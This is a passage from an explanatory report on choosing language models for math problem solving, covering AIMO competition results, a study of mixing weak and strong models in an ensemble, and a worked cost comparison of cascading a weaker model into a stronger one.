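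Nitarach's results from the third AIMO competition support the same conclusion. With the same eight attempts per problem, the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0 of 50 problems over three runs, compared with 39.3 for gpt-oss-120b. None of the changes to the prompt came close to closing this gap of about eight problems.

Giving gpt-oss-20b more attempts didn't make up the difference either. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 26 problems in a single run. The five-hour limit left about 340 seconds per problem, so adding attempts left less time for each, and the share that succeeded fell from 61% to 52%. gpt-oss-120b solved 36 problems with three attempts at each, although that was also a single run and used a different prompt.

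However, a larger model isn't always stronger. Nemotron-Super-120B has about as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b. With three attempts, it solved 23 problems, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 28.3. Buyers therefore need to compare models on problems like their own rather than by size.

### Can a weak partner help a strong model?

By contrast, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, found that the most helpful partner was sometimes a model that was weak on its own. In their system, one model reads answers from several others and writes the final answer. The most accurate of those other models was often not the most helpful.

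An artificial example shows how this is possible. Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" if the sum of three clues, each 0 or 1, is odd. The model that writes the final answer has one clue, and two partners have one each. Neither partner's clue alone predicts the answer better than a coin flip, but the three clues together determine it. Two other partners that are each right 80% of the time would score much higher individually, but no pair except the two with the clues would raise the final accuracy above 90%.

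The experiments used eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with five prompts each. On about 1,600 contest problems, a model called Aya wrote the final answer after reading a selection of the others' answers:

| Answers that Aya read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Five from the most accurate model | 34.9% |
| The five most accurate combinations of model and prompt | 37.7% |
| Five chosen for how much they helped Aya | 65.4% |
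| All 40 | 65.8% |

Five answers from the same model tended to be all correct or all wrong, so the extra answers gave Aya little new information. On the other two benchmarks, which test causal reasoning and broad knowledge, the choice of partner models mattered much less.

This doesn't contradict Ma and Zhang, because the experiment was very different from ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues turned each contest problem into a choice between the right answer and four random numbers, and they switched off step-by-step reasoning to save money. The table also has no row for the strongest model alone, which is the alternative a buyer cares about. Finding the best five took 16,000 calls to Aya on 400 problems with known answers. A method based only on how well the partners' answers predicted the right one needed no calls to Aya and reached 61.1%.

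### A budget for 1,000 problems

The following example puts these costs together. The prices and the stronger model's accuracy are invented, so only the pattern matters.

- The weaker model costs $1 per million tokens. Its accuracy and token counts are the averages that Saparkhan and colleagues report for MATH.
- The stronger model costs 5 cents per problem and solves 90% of them.
- The weaker model's first text solution and first program match on 600 of the 1,000 problems. These answers are right 95% of the time, and the stronger model would get 98% of the same problems right.
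- The cascade accepts matching answers and sends the other 400 problems to the stronger model, which solves 78% of them.

The last three columns add the cost of errors to the model bill.

| Approach | Model bill | Errors | Total at $0.05 per error | At $1 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, one text solution | $1.50 | 340 | $19 | $342 | $3,402 |
| Weaker model, 40 text solutions | $60.00 | 258 | $73 | $318 | $2,640 |
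| Weaker model, 20 text and 20 code | $54.70 | 237 | $67 | $292 | $2,425 |
| Weaker model, first text-code match | $11.00 | 242 | $23 | $253 | $2,431 |
| Cascade | $22.73 | 118 | $29 | $141 | $1,203 |
| Stronger model, one solution | $50.00 | 100 | $55 | $150 | $1,050 |

If an error costs less than about 10 cents, a single text solution from the weaker model is cheapest. From there up to about $1.50, the cascade is cheapest. It costs $27.27 less than the stronger model but makes 18 more errors, so it saves about $1.52 per extra error. If an error costs more than that, the stronger model alone is the better choice. For comparison, a mistake that takes someone five minutes to fix at $20 an hour costs $1.67.

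When the stronger model costs 5 cents per problem, combining text and code within the weaker model is never the cheapest option, though stopping at the first match comes very close when an error costs about 10 cents. If the stronger model costs 10 cents per problem, stopping at the first match is cheapest when an error costs between about 10 and 26 cents, and the cascade remains worthwhile up to about $3.20 per error. If the stronger model costs half a cent per problem, the cascade saves only 27 cents in total, which hardly justifies 18 extra errors.

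Running the programs adds almost nothing to the cost. Even the full vote, with 20 programs per problem, needs only about 2.3 hours of processor time, or 23 cents at an assumed 10 cents an hour. Staff time can cost much more. If setting up the sandbox and the answer matching takes one day at $500, that is more than all the model bills in the table combined. Spread over a million problems, the setup adds 50 cents per thousand, but for a single batch of 1,000 it far exceeds the cascade's $27 saving.
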